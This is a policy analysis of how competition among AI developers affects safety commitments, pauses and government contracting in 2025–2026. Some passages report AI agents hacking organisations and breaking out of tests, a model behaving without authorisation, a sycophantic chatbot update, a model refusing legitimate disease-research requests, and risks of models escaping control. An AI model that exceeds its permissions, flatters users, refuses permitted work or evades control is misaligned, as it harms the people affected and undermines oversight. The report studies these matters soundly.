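The competitor clauses depend on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other models. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a developer's safeguards may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but argue that developers could rarely be confident that it applied.

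A developer would first have to know that its rival's model had the dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it was still determining whether the model had passed a threshold, and it would know even less about a rival's model. A developer would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker, but developers keep some safeguards secret and lack rigorous ways to measure even their own. A developer under pressure to release has an incentive to interpret this uncertainty in its own favour.

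The developer would then have to show that relaxing its safeguards adds little risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. An incompetent criminal may try only the best-known chatbot, and a skilled one may use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code.

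The harm from accidents also depends on how many users each developer has. Suppose a small developer has 10 million users and its chatbot harms one in 100,000 of them with dangerous medical advice. A larger developer has 90 million users and harms one in a million. Together they harm 190 people. If the larger developer relaxes its safeguards to the smaller one's level, the total rises to 1,000. The larger developer's safeguards are therefore useful even when its rival's are poor.

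Williams and colleagues also describe a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the chance that at least one escapes. With six independent developers at the same level, the chance would be almost 6%. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when developers judge each increase accurately. Suppose the industry has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and five developers each relax their safeguards twice. Each time, the developer correctly calculates that its change raises the total risk by a tenth of its current level, and decides that this is small. After ten changes, the chance of disaster is 2.6%, although no single change added more than a quarter of a percentage point. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice water slowly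 heating up.

The standard could also fall suddenly. If several developers have competitor clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their safeguards at once. Polborn's model has a similar result, with every developer ending up as lax as the least careful one. Williams and colleagues contrast these clauses, which let a developer use rivals' weaker safety as an excuse, with a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

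These are effects the clauses could have. The brief, which GovAI did not send for formal peer review, describes no case in which a developer has used one. Developers also have reasons not to use them. A reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, and a company that recognised a risk and then removed its safeguard against it would find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

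### The companies' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

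This argument is reasonable for a developer that really is more careful than those that would overtake it, but every developer can believe this about itself. If two companies each think that the other would handle the lead badly, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its earlier promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

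A second reason has less to do with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not pass a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

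Close rivals strengthen a company's incentive to understate the danger of its models, because a company that pauses is more likely to be overtaken. A strict promise to pause can then lead the company to deceive itself about its models. A looser promise may produce more honest reports, so the public would know more about the danger but have less assurance that the company would act on it.

### Shorter tests and earlier releases

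The evidence that developers have cut testing because of competition is thin. When OpenAI published its new framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish why the reviews became shorter. The new framework relied partly on automated tests, which could save time without making the results worse. Competition is also a plausible reason, since GPT-4's long lead was over by then.

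Companies' own documents are better evidence of what changed, though not of why. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the same OpenAI update because it no longer required the company to test whether a model could spread disinformation. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that some recent tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look safer than it was.

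On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models that might be dangerous enough to need better protection from theft. The standard had already excluded some sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop, and now it excluded all of them. Eight days later, Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason for the change was that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on their doing so. That may be right, but the timing suggests that the approaching release at least influenced when Anthropic made the change.

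None of these documents names a rival as the reason. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a safety team has shrunk. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. It concludes that greater competition can weaken ethics staff even where a company keeps its formal oversight. It proposes plausible mechanisms, such as deadlines that leave reviewers too little time and ethics teams that can advise on a release but not stop it. But the paper studies only companies under strong competition and does not measure how strong it is. Without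 companies that faced less competition, it cannot separate the effect of rivals from that of growth, investors or changes in management.

### The delays of 2026

Several delays in 2026 are easier to date than changes in testing. The table lists them with the events that came shortly before.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for deployment, and its largest planned training run of this kind for longer | Its AI had hacked Hugging Face, and tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
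| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Claude had hacked three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers had raised safety concerns |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic had listed its shares, and some staff had called for a halt |

The August pauses look most like responses to incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI also stopped much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity until this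 work could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait as long as that took.

OpenAI said that its new measures were not solely a response to the attack. Its tests of Astra support this. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the "critical" level, for which OpenAI's existing framework already called for stronger safeguards. If the framework helped prompt the measures, it constrained OpenAI at a time when rivals were close and OpenAI could have tried to use its competitor clause. Public scrutiny was also growing, but the discovery that its agents could break out of a test gave OpenAI enough reason to stop even without outside pressure.

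Safeguards also slow a developer down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to a whole training run, ten weeks of work would take twelve on the same chips. A developer typically stays at the top for seven weeks, so losing two of them would be a substantial loss.

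Anthropic's August pause followed a similar discovery. On 30 July the company disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier may have influenced Anthropic, since it gave every other developer a reason to check its own logs, but Anthropic's review had also found a problem to fix.

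On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Such behaviour is a danger to the public and a fault that customers would notice, because few companies want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Concern for safety, pressure from staff and commercial caution could therefore each explain the halt about equally well.

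OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. It had therefore given up one release without leaving the frontier for long.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is the best candidate for voluntary restraint. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved this stage from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The delay does not affect the models that customers already use.

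Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January and is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that no incident had prompted the decision.

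The delay went beyond Anthropic's written commitments. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about equally capable, so Anthropic had no significant lead, and it hardly had strong evidence that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control. So even a company's own competitor clause can be a poor predictor of what it will do.

Outsiders cannot see how much time Anthropic has given up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay, though far from all. They also cannot tell from the announcement whether the training run would otherwise have been ready in November. The movement of staff is more convincing evidence of a sacrifice, because it slows several kinds of work at once and would be awkward to fake in front of thousands of employees.

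If this was a response to an outside demand, the demand most likely came from employees. An Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan refers to earlier Axios reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees are unnamed, but Amodei's essay confirmed part of the reporting. Government pressure is a weaker explanation, because Amodei was asking Congress for stricter rules than it had shown any sign of passing. He may have hoped that going first would make his request more credible.

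Commercial interest could also explain some of the decision. Stolen weights would let a competitor use a model that Anthropic had paid to train, so better security protects the company's owners as well as the public. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, both of which a profit-seeking company might well do.

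The stock listing is harder to interpret. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the most in history, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Mills had argued in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic needed ever better models to justify the valuations they hoped for. On that view, a delay was easier to announce after the sale. However, a listed company with a great deal of cash may also find it easier to wait, and has more to lose from a disaster. The dates alone cannot show which, if any, of these factors mattered.

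### Did rivals match one another?

Amodei (2026) believes competition itself can spread good practices, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

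Amodei gives a good account of how competition could make developers more responsive. Skilled researchers are scarce, and they have more influence when they can choose among four employers than when they can work for only one. But Amodei is recalling cases that support his company's strategy, and developers can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He also concedes that competition can cause a race to the bottom, and that a leading company is better able to raise other companies' standards but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

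In a race to the top, a developer would take a burdensome step soon after a rival did, without being prompted by an incident or order of its own, and then carry it out. The closest example in 2026 began on 12 September, when Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access inside Anthropic that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

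The speed of Altman's reply makes rivalry a plausible reason for it. If he had said nothing, recruits and journalists would have asked why. But both companies had also recently disclosed serious incidents and had the same reasons to reassure governments. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that its own promised evaluators have started, although its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how it contains and monitors its models.

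Anthropic's six-week delay did not produce a matching delay. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the limit only as safeguards improve. They also wanted common rules so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. UA.News' comparison of the two statements mentions no delay by OpenAI. A company gives up much less by proposing industry-wide limits than by delaying on its own, so OpenAI's response is what one would expect if it was willing to make similar statements but not a similar sacrifice. Three days is too short to rule out a later response.

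Antitrust law may discourage firmer agreements. Felstead lists a joint pause among the ways developers could cooperate on safety, but an agreement between competitors to produce less can look like a cartel. Developers may therefore have to announce their delays separately and hope that others follow, which makes a shared slowdown less likely even when all of them would prefer one.

Some safety practices have spread beyond the leading developers. The 13 organisations with safety policies in October 2025 included the Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati company G42 and Shanghai AI Lab. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first policies within a single month, which is better explained by promises that several companies had made to governments than by companies copying one another in turn. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had still not published a policy by October 2025.

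Competitor clauses also spread. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and within six months the other five developers in the table had included some comparison with other companies' models or tools. Developers can copy a rival's exemptions as easily as its safeguards, so the number of companies with a safety policy is a poor measure of a race to the top.

Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown, and by Zuckerberg's account it was not matching anyone when it delayed Muse. KTVU reports that Muse hacked another company during a security test in August, which seems a likelier reason for extra security work than anything a rival did.

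Google also does not seem to have shown the same restraint. On 18 September, after a newspaper asked, it disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. It released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Google may have delayed other work without announcing it, but its conduct suggests that an incident and a rival's example together are not always enough to make a developer visibly pause.

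### Did smaller leads bring less restraint?

In 2026, leads were short, yet developers announced several costly delays. That counts against the simplest prediction, that a close rival makes a developer unwilling to wait. But the models had also become more dangerous and had broken into real organisations. A frightening discovery may make a company slow down, but by less than it would have with a longer lead.

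Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude model for about six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety. Its 2026 delay of six weeks is about a quarter as long. The second delay may still be the larger sacrifice relative to the lead Anthropic could lose, because six weeks is most of the time that a model now typically stays at the top. The comparison is rough because the first delay held back a finished product, while the 2026 delay postponed the start of training.

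Comparing companies at a single point in time does not settle the question either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two closest to the frontier, announced the most restraint, while Google released several models as it tried to catch up. This fits the idea that those who are behind take more risks, though the two-player race experiment found only weak support for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more about their internal work, so some of the difference may be in what outsiders can see.

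As expected, developers promised less in writing as their rivals came closer, though they sometimes did more than they had promised. Anthropic's first policy, published when GPT-4 was far ahead of other models, allowed almost no exceptions for what rivals did. By 2026, when the lead changed hands every few months, Anthropic promised to delay on its own only if it was clearly ahead.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. If OpenAI or Google has moved clearly ahead by January 2027 and Anthropic still extends the delay, that will be much stronger evidence that a developer can put safety before its competitive position.

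## Cases of public pressure and government purchasing

The delays of 2026 mostly followed problems that developers had found in their own models, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers respond to outsiders. Cases in which an outsider asked for a specific change are more direct evidence. The relevant details in each case are whether the outsider could turn to a rival, whether they did, what the developer changed and how soon, and whether the change lasted.

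The case with the fullest public record is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, and the department turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. Having several suppliers made it easier for the department to insist on its terms. It is much less clear that this helped the people Anthropic wanted the two restrictions to protect.

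### Users, families and regulators

Three shorter cases show how much a developer's response depends on who makes the demand. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. They noticed the fault immediately and could easily have switched to another company's chatbot. But OpenAI only had to restore an earlier version, which was easy enough that a company without rivals might have done the same. Competition would also do less to curb milder flattery, because customers who enjoy it have no reason to leave.

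OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI strengthened their protections for teenagers after families sued them. Competition could have made these companies less willing to act, since a teenager who dislikes an age check can look for a chatbot without one. The lawsuits are a more likely reason for the change than competition, because a lawsuit threatens a developer even if no customer leaves.

In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok after a public outcry over sexualised pictures of real people. The people in the pictures could not protect themselves by switching chatbots, because other people were using Grok to make the pictures. The restrictions might even have led some of those users to leave xAI. Regulators had also begun to act, and they can fine a company or block its service whether or not its customers are satisfied. Rivals could still have helped the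 regulators indirectly, because xAI could hardly claim that refusing such requests was impossible if another developer's image tool already refused them.

Government agencies can also complain as ordinary customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. Judge Rita Lin describes the episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her main ruling on the Pentagon dispute. She found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Disease researchers had a good reason to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic could help them without loosening the rules for everyone else.

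### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's demand was harder to meet. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy let the Pentagon use its models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

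These prohibitions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. At first, the department did not treat the prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. By then the department had chosen Google's Gemini for the platform and was adding ChatGPT and Grok, so several competing developers faced the same demand at about the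 same time.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would stop the company from working with the department, its partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through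 which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A buyer has more reason to use compulsion when it lacks good alternatives and can't credibly threaten to leave. Hegseth may have been unsure how well the department could manage without Claude, or he may have only wanted to frighten Anthropic. Either way, a developer without rivals would have been harder to replace, but the government could still have tried to force it to comply.

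Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. According to Fortune (2026), this happened just before the Iran war, which made a quick replacement more urgent and more difficult.

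### How quickly the government could leave

Civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended them on the day of Trump's order, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise reports can switch to another in minutes.

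The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Anthropic had been the first leading developer with models on the government's classified networks, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. If they apply similar checks to a rival's model, replacing Claude would take far longer than benchmark scores suggest. The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

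Some private companies left Anthropic too, including a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract that switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. These customers could also switch to close rivals, but their departure would have punished Anthropic for displeasing the government, whatever they thought of the two restrictions.

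In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers by arguing that the department's formal letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. That scope was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's announcement, but a contractor that depends on the military might still drop Claude to be safe.

The government did not avoid Anthropic entirely. In April, Anthropic began offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Judge Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun to use it. The agencies may have wanted Mythos because rivals had nothing as useful for this work. The timing fits that explanation, although by then Lin had also temporarily blocked the wider ban. If that explanation is right, the government's willingness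 to do without Anthropic depended on how good the next-best model was, as the bargaining models predict.

### What OpenAI accepted

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the department late on 27 February. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reports that the agreement included the two conditions that Anthropic had insisted on and the department had refused: no domestic mass surveillance, and human oversight of decisions to use lethal force.

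The contract itself is less clear. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows the department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. Anthropic had refused very similar wording. OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as those that might control an autonomous weapon. OpenAI also runs its own safety systems, including classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of request), which it says let it check whether the department crosses OpenAI's red lines.

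OpenAI therefore had a way, which Anthropic lacked, to detect violations, but detection is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on it. Suppose a classifier flags a request to combine millions of Americans' public posts, purchases and travel records, and the department insists that the request is lawful. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to block an important customer that had just punished another supplier for refusing.

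Amodei called the agreement's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo. The news site The Information published the memo, and Lin's ruling describes it. Amodei knew a great deal about the negotiations, but he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the government's business.

The agreement also casts some doubt on the department's stated reason for rejecting Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that Anthropic had no technical means of doing either after delivering a model. OpenAI, by contrast, can update its classifiers while the department uses its system. If the department was mainly worried about a supplier keeping control after delivery, OpenAI's offer was not an obvious improvement.

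Competition may have spread Anthropic's two conditions to OpenAI, which would be a small race to the top, or it may have let the department get a weaker version of them from a more willing supplier, which would be a race to the bottom. Which of these happened depends on how the department uses the models, and most of that use is secret.

### Buying elsewhere and punishing a supplier

Claims about competition need to separate the department's choice of supplier from the government's wider measures against Anthropic, as Judge Lin did. When she temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports. In her August ruling, she held that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that the wider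 measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first.

Choosing another supplier is what Hirschman called exit, and it works better when there are good rivals. No ordinary customer can forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic, and that power does not depend on rivals. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

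Anthropic's refusal is therefore hard to use as a measure of how developers respond to an ordinary large customer. The company risked a much larger loss than any customer could normally impose. The threat may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared the same treatment, and a company that fears it may give in before a disagreement becomes public.

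In a parallel case under a different law, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

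On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

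The legal position may still change because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

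The March injunction did not bring back the department's business with Anthropic. The department's chief technology officer said afterward that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The injunction did not require the department to buy from Anthropic. A court can stop a government from punishing a supplier, but a government with alternatives can still buy from someone else.

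### When the government and the public want different things

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should decide how the armed forces act. This is a serious argument, because if a developer could veto lawful military operations, a few executives whom voters cannot remove would have power over decisions for which voters hold the government responsible.

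But "lawful" may protect the public less than it seems to. An analyst can already read one person's public posts, but there isn't enough staff time to do this for everyone. A model could read the posts of 100 million people and build a file on each. The loss of privacy would be far greater, even though the law and the kind of information would be the same. Voters may want new limits before the government uses this ability, but they take no part in a department's contract negotiations.

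A developer that does what a government asks can become less responsive to the people that government is supposed to represent. In this dispute, OpenAI met more of the department's demand than Anthropic did. Anthropic's refusal was not responsiveness to the public either, because the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. It was following its own judgement, which happened to protect some members of the public from a use they might have opposed.

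Such refusals are less effective when there are more suppliers. Suppose each developer independently has a 30% chance of accepting a government's terms. With two developers, the chance that at least one accepts is 51%, and with four it is 76%. The government needs only one willing supplier, much as the least careful developer sets the risk in Polborn's model. Having more suppliers also helps a government that wants something good, such as independent safety testing, if it is willing to buy only from a developer that agrees.

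One developer's refusal can encourage others to refuse, while severe punishment for refusing can discourage them. Developers could also agree on common limits, but competition law makes that risky, and a government might choose a weaker or foreign supplier instead. A law restricting the government's own use of AI would be more reliable because it would apply whichever company won the contract.

Customers and employees could also reward or punish the two companies. Customers could switch to Claude if they disliked OpenAI's agreement, or to ChatGPT if they disliked Anthropic's refusal. App downloads would be a poor measure of these opinions because a dispute between a president and an AI company gives both developers publicity, many users pay nothing, and someone who installs Claude may keep using ChatGPT. Cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence, especially if they stayed cancelled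 for several months.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival. The outcome could affect them too, because a developer that could lose business for criticising a government might also discourage criticism by its staff. But their brief did not stop either company from supplying the department.

1789 Capital, a firm associated with the president's eldest son, abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The withdrawal would have been more damaging if Anthropic had struggled to raise money elsewhere. But Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that it had plenty of other willing investors, which probably gave it more freedom to displease the government.

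### Comparing the cases

| Who made the demand | What they wanted | Could they turn to a rival? | What the developer did | How soon and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Less flattery | Yes, easily | OpenAI withdrew the update | Within days; flattery could return in another model |
| Families of teenagers | More protection | Yes, but a teenager could choose a less careful chatbot | OpenAI and Character.AI added protections | After lawsuits; lasting effect unclear |
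| The public and regulators, January 2026 | An end to sexualised images of real people on Grok | The people pictured could not | xAI restricted its image tools | The same month; lasting effect unclear |
| The CDC, 2025 | Fewer refusals of legitimate requests | Probably | Anthropic helped to fix the problem | Promptly, by Anthropic's account; no sign of further complaint |
| The Pentagon, from Anthropic | All lawful uses | Yes, but slowly on classified systems | Anthropic dropped most limits and kept two | Over several months; it still held to both when it lost the business |
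| The Pentagon, from OpenAI | All lawful uses | Yes | OpenAI accepted similar wording and added technical controls | Announced hours after the ban; use is mostly secret |

Developers changed fastest when the changes required little of them or when the people asking could cause them serious losses. Such losses could come from courts and regulators as well as from rivals. In the Pentagon case, rivals clearly helped the buyer to leave, but Anthropic still kept its two limits. A customer that can leave therefore has more influence over which company supplies it than over what a determined supplier will agree to.

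These cases cannot show how often developers respond to outside demands, because most became known through a public quarrel. The CDC's complaint is an exception, but few people would have heard of it if the government had not used it in court against Anthropic. Hegseth said that other vendors had never objected to the department's terms. If he was right, some may have accepted the demand without anyone writing about it.

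Looking only at public disputes can considerably distort estimates of how often developers meet demands. For example, developers might receive 100 demands in a year, quietly granting 20 and ignoring 70. The other ten become public disputes, and developers give in on eight of them. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that developers meet 80% of demands, but the true figure would be 28%. Reports also tend to cover an outcry more closely than its aftermath, so they are especially poor evidence of whether a change lasted.

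All the developers in these cases had rivals, so we can't tell from these cases alone how a developer without rivals would have behaved. OpenAI might have restored the old ChatGPT anyway, and xAI might have restricted Grok sooner if it had not been trying to attract users from larger companies. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic and never tested whether he could compel it to supply Claude on his terms.

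## Compliance with AI rules, and lobbying over them

The disputes over ChatGPT, Grok and Claude each concerned one or two companies. A law or joint promise makes the same demand of many developers at once, so it allows a comparison of frontier developers with those behind them. Frontier companies have a better record of keeping voluntary promises, though they may already have been doing much of what they promised. They have also become more active in trying to shape the laws that could replace those promises.

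### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies made the same eight commitments to the White House. Seven companies joined in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting the models' weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and cannot do.

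In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

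| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Other companies | 10 | 41% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13% |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Meta and Amazon met 20 each, and Apple met four. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to mean anything, given how often the two scorers disagreed.

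The leaders therefore seem to have complied more than the followers. But several companies outside the Forum, such as Adobe and Palantir, do not compete to build the best general-purpose model, and some of the commitments hardly apply to them. Comparing OpenAI with Meta is fairer, and the gap between them is much smaller.

The original July 2023 commitments also placed more demands on leading developers than on followers, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company whose new model matched GPT-4 without beating it had promised nothing about that model. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

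All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only Google and Inflection gave enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores partly reflect secrecy, because a company can protect its weights well without disclosing how.

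None of these scores measures responsiveness, because a developer that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 earned the same point as one that started because the White House asked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did well because the commitments already suited the way they worked.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for severe risk, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise makes no exception for what rivals do, so it is hard to reconcile with the clauses that let several developers relax their safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

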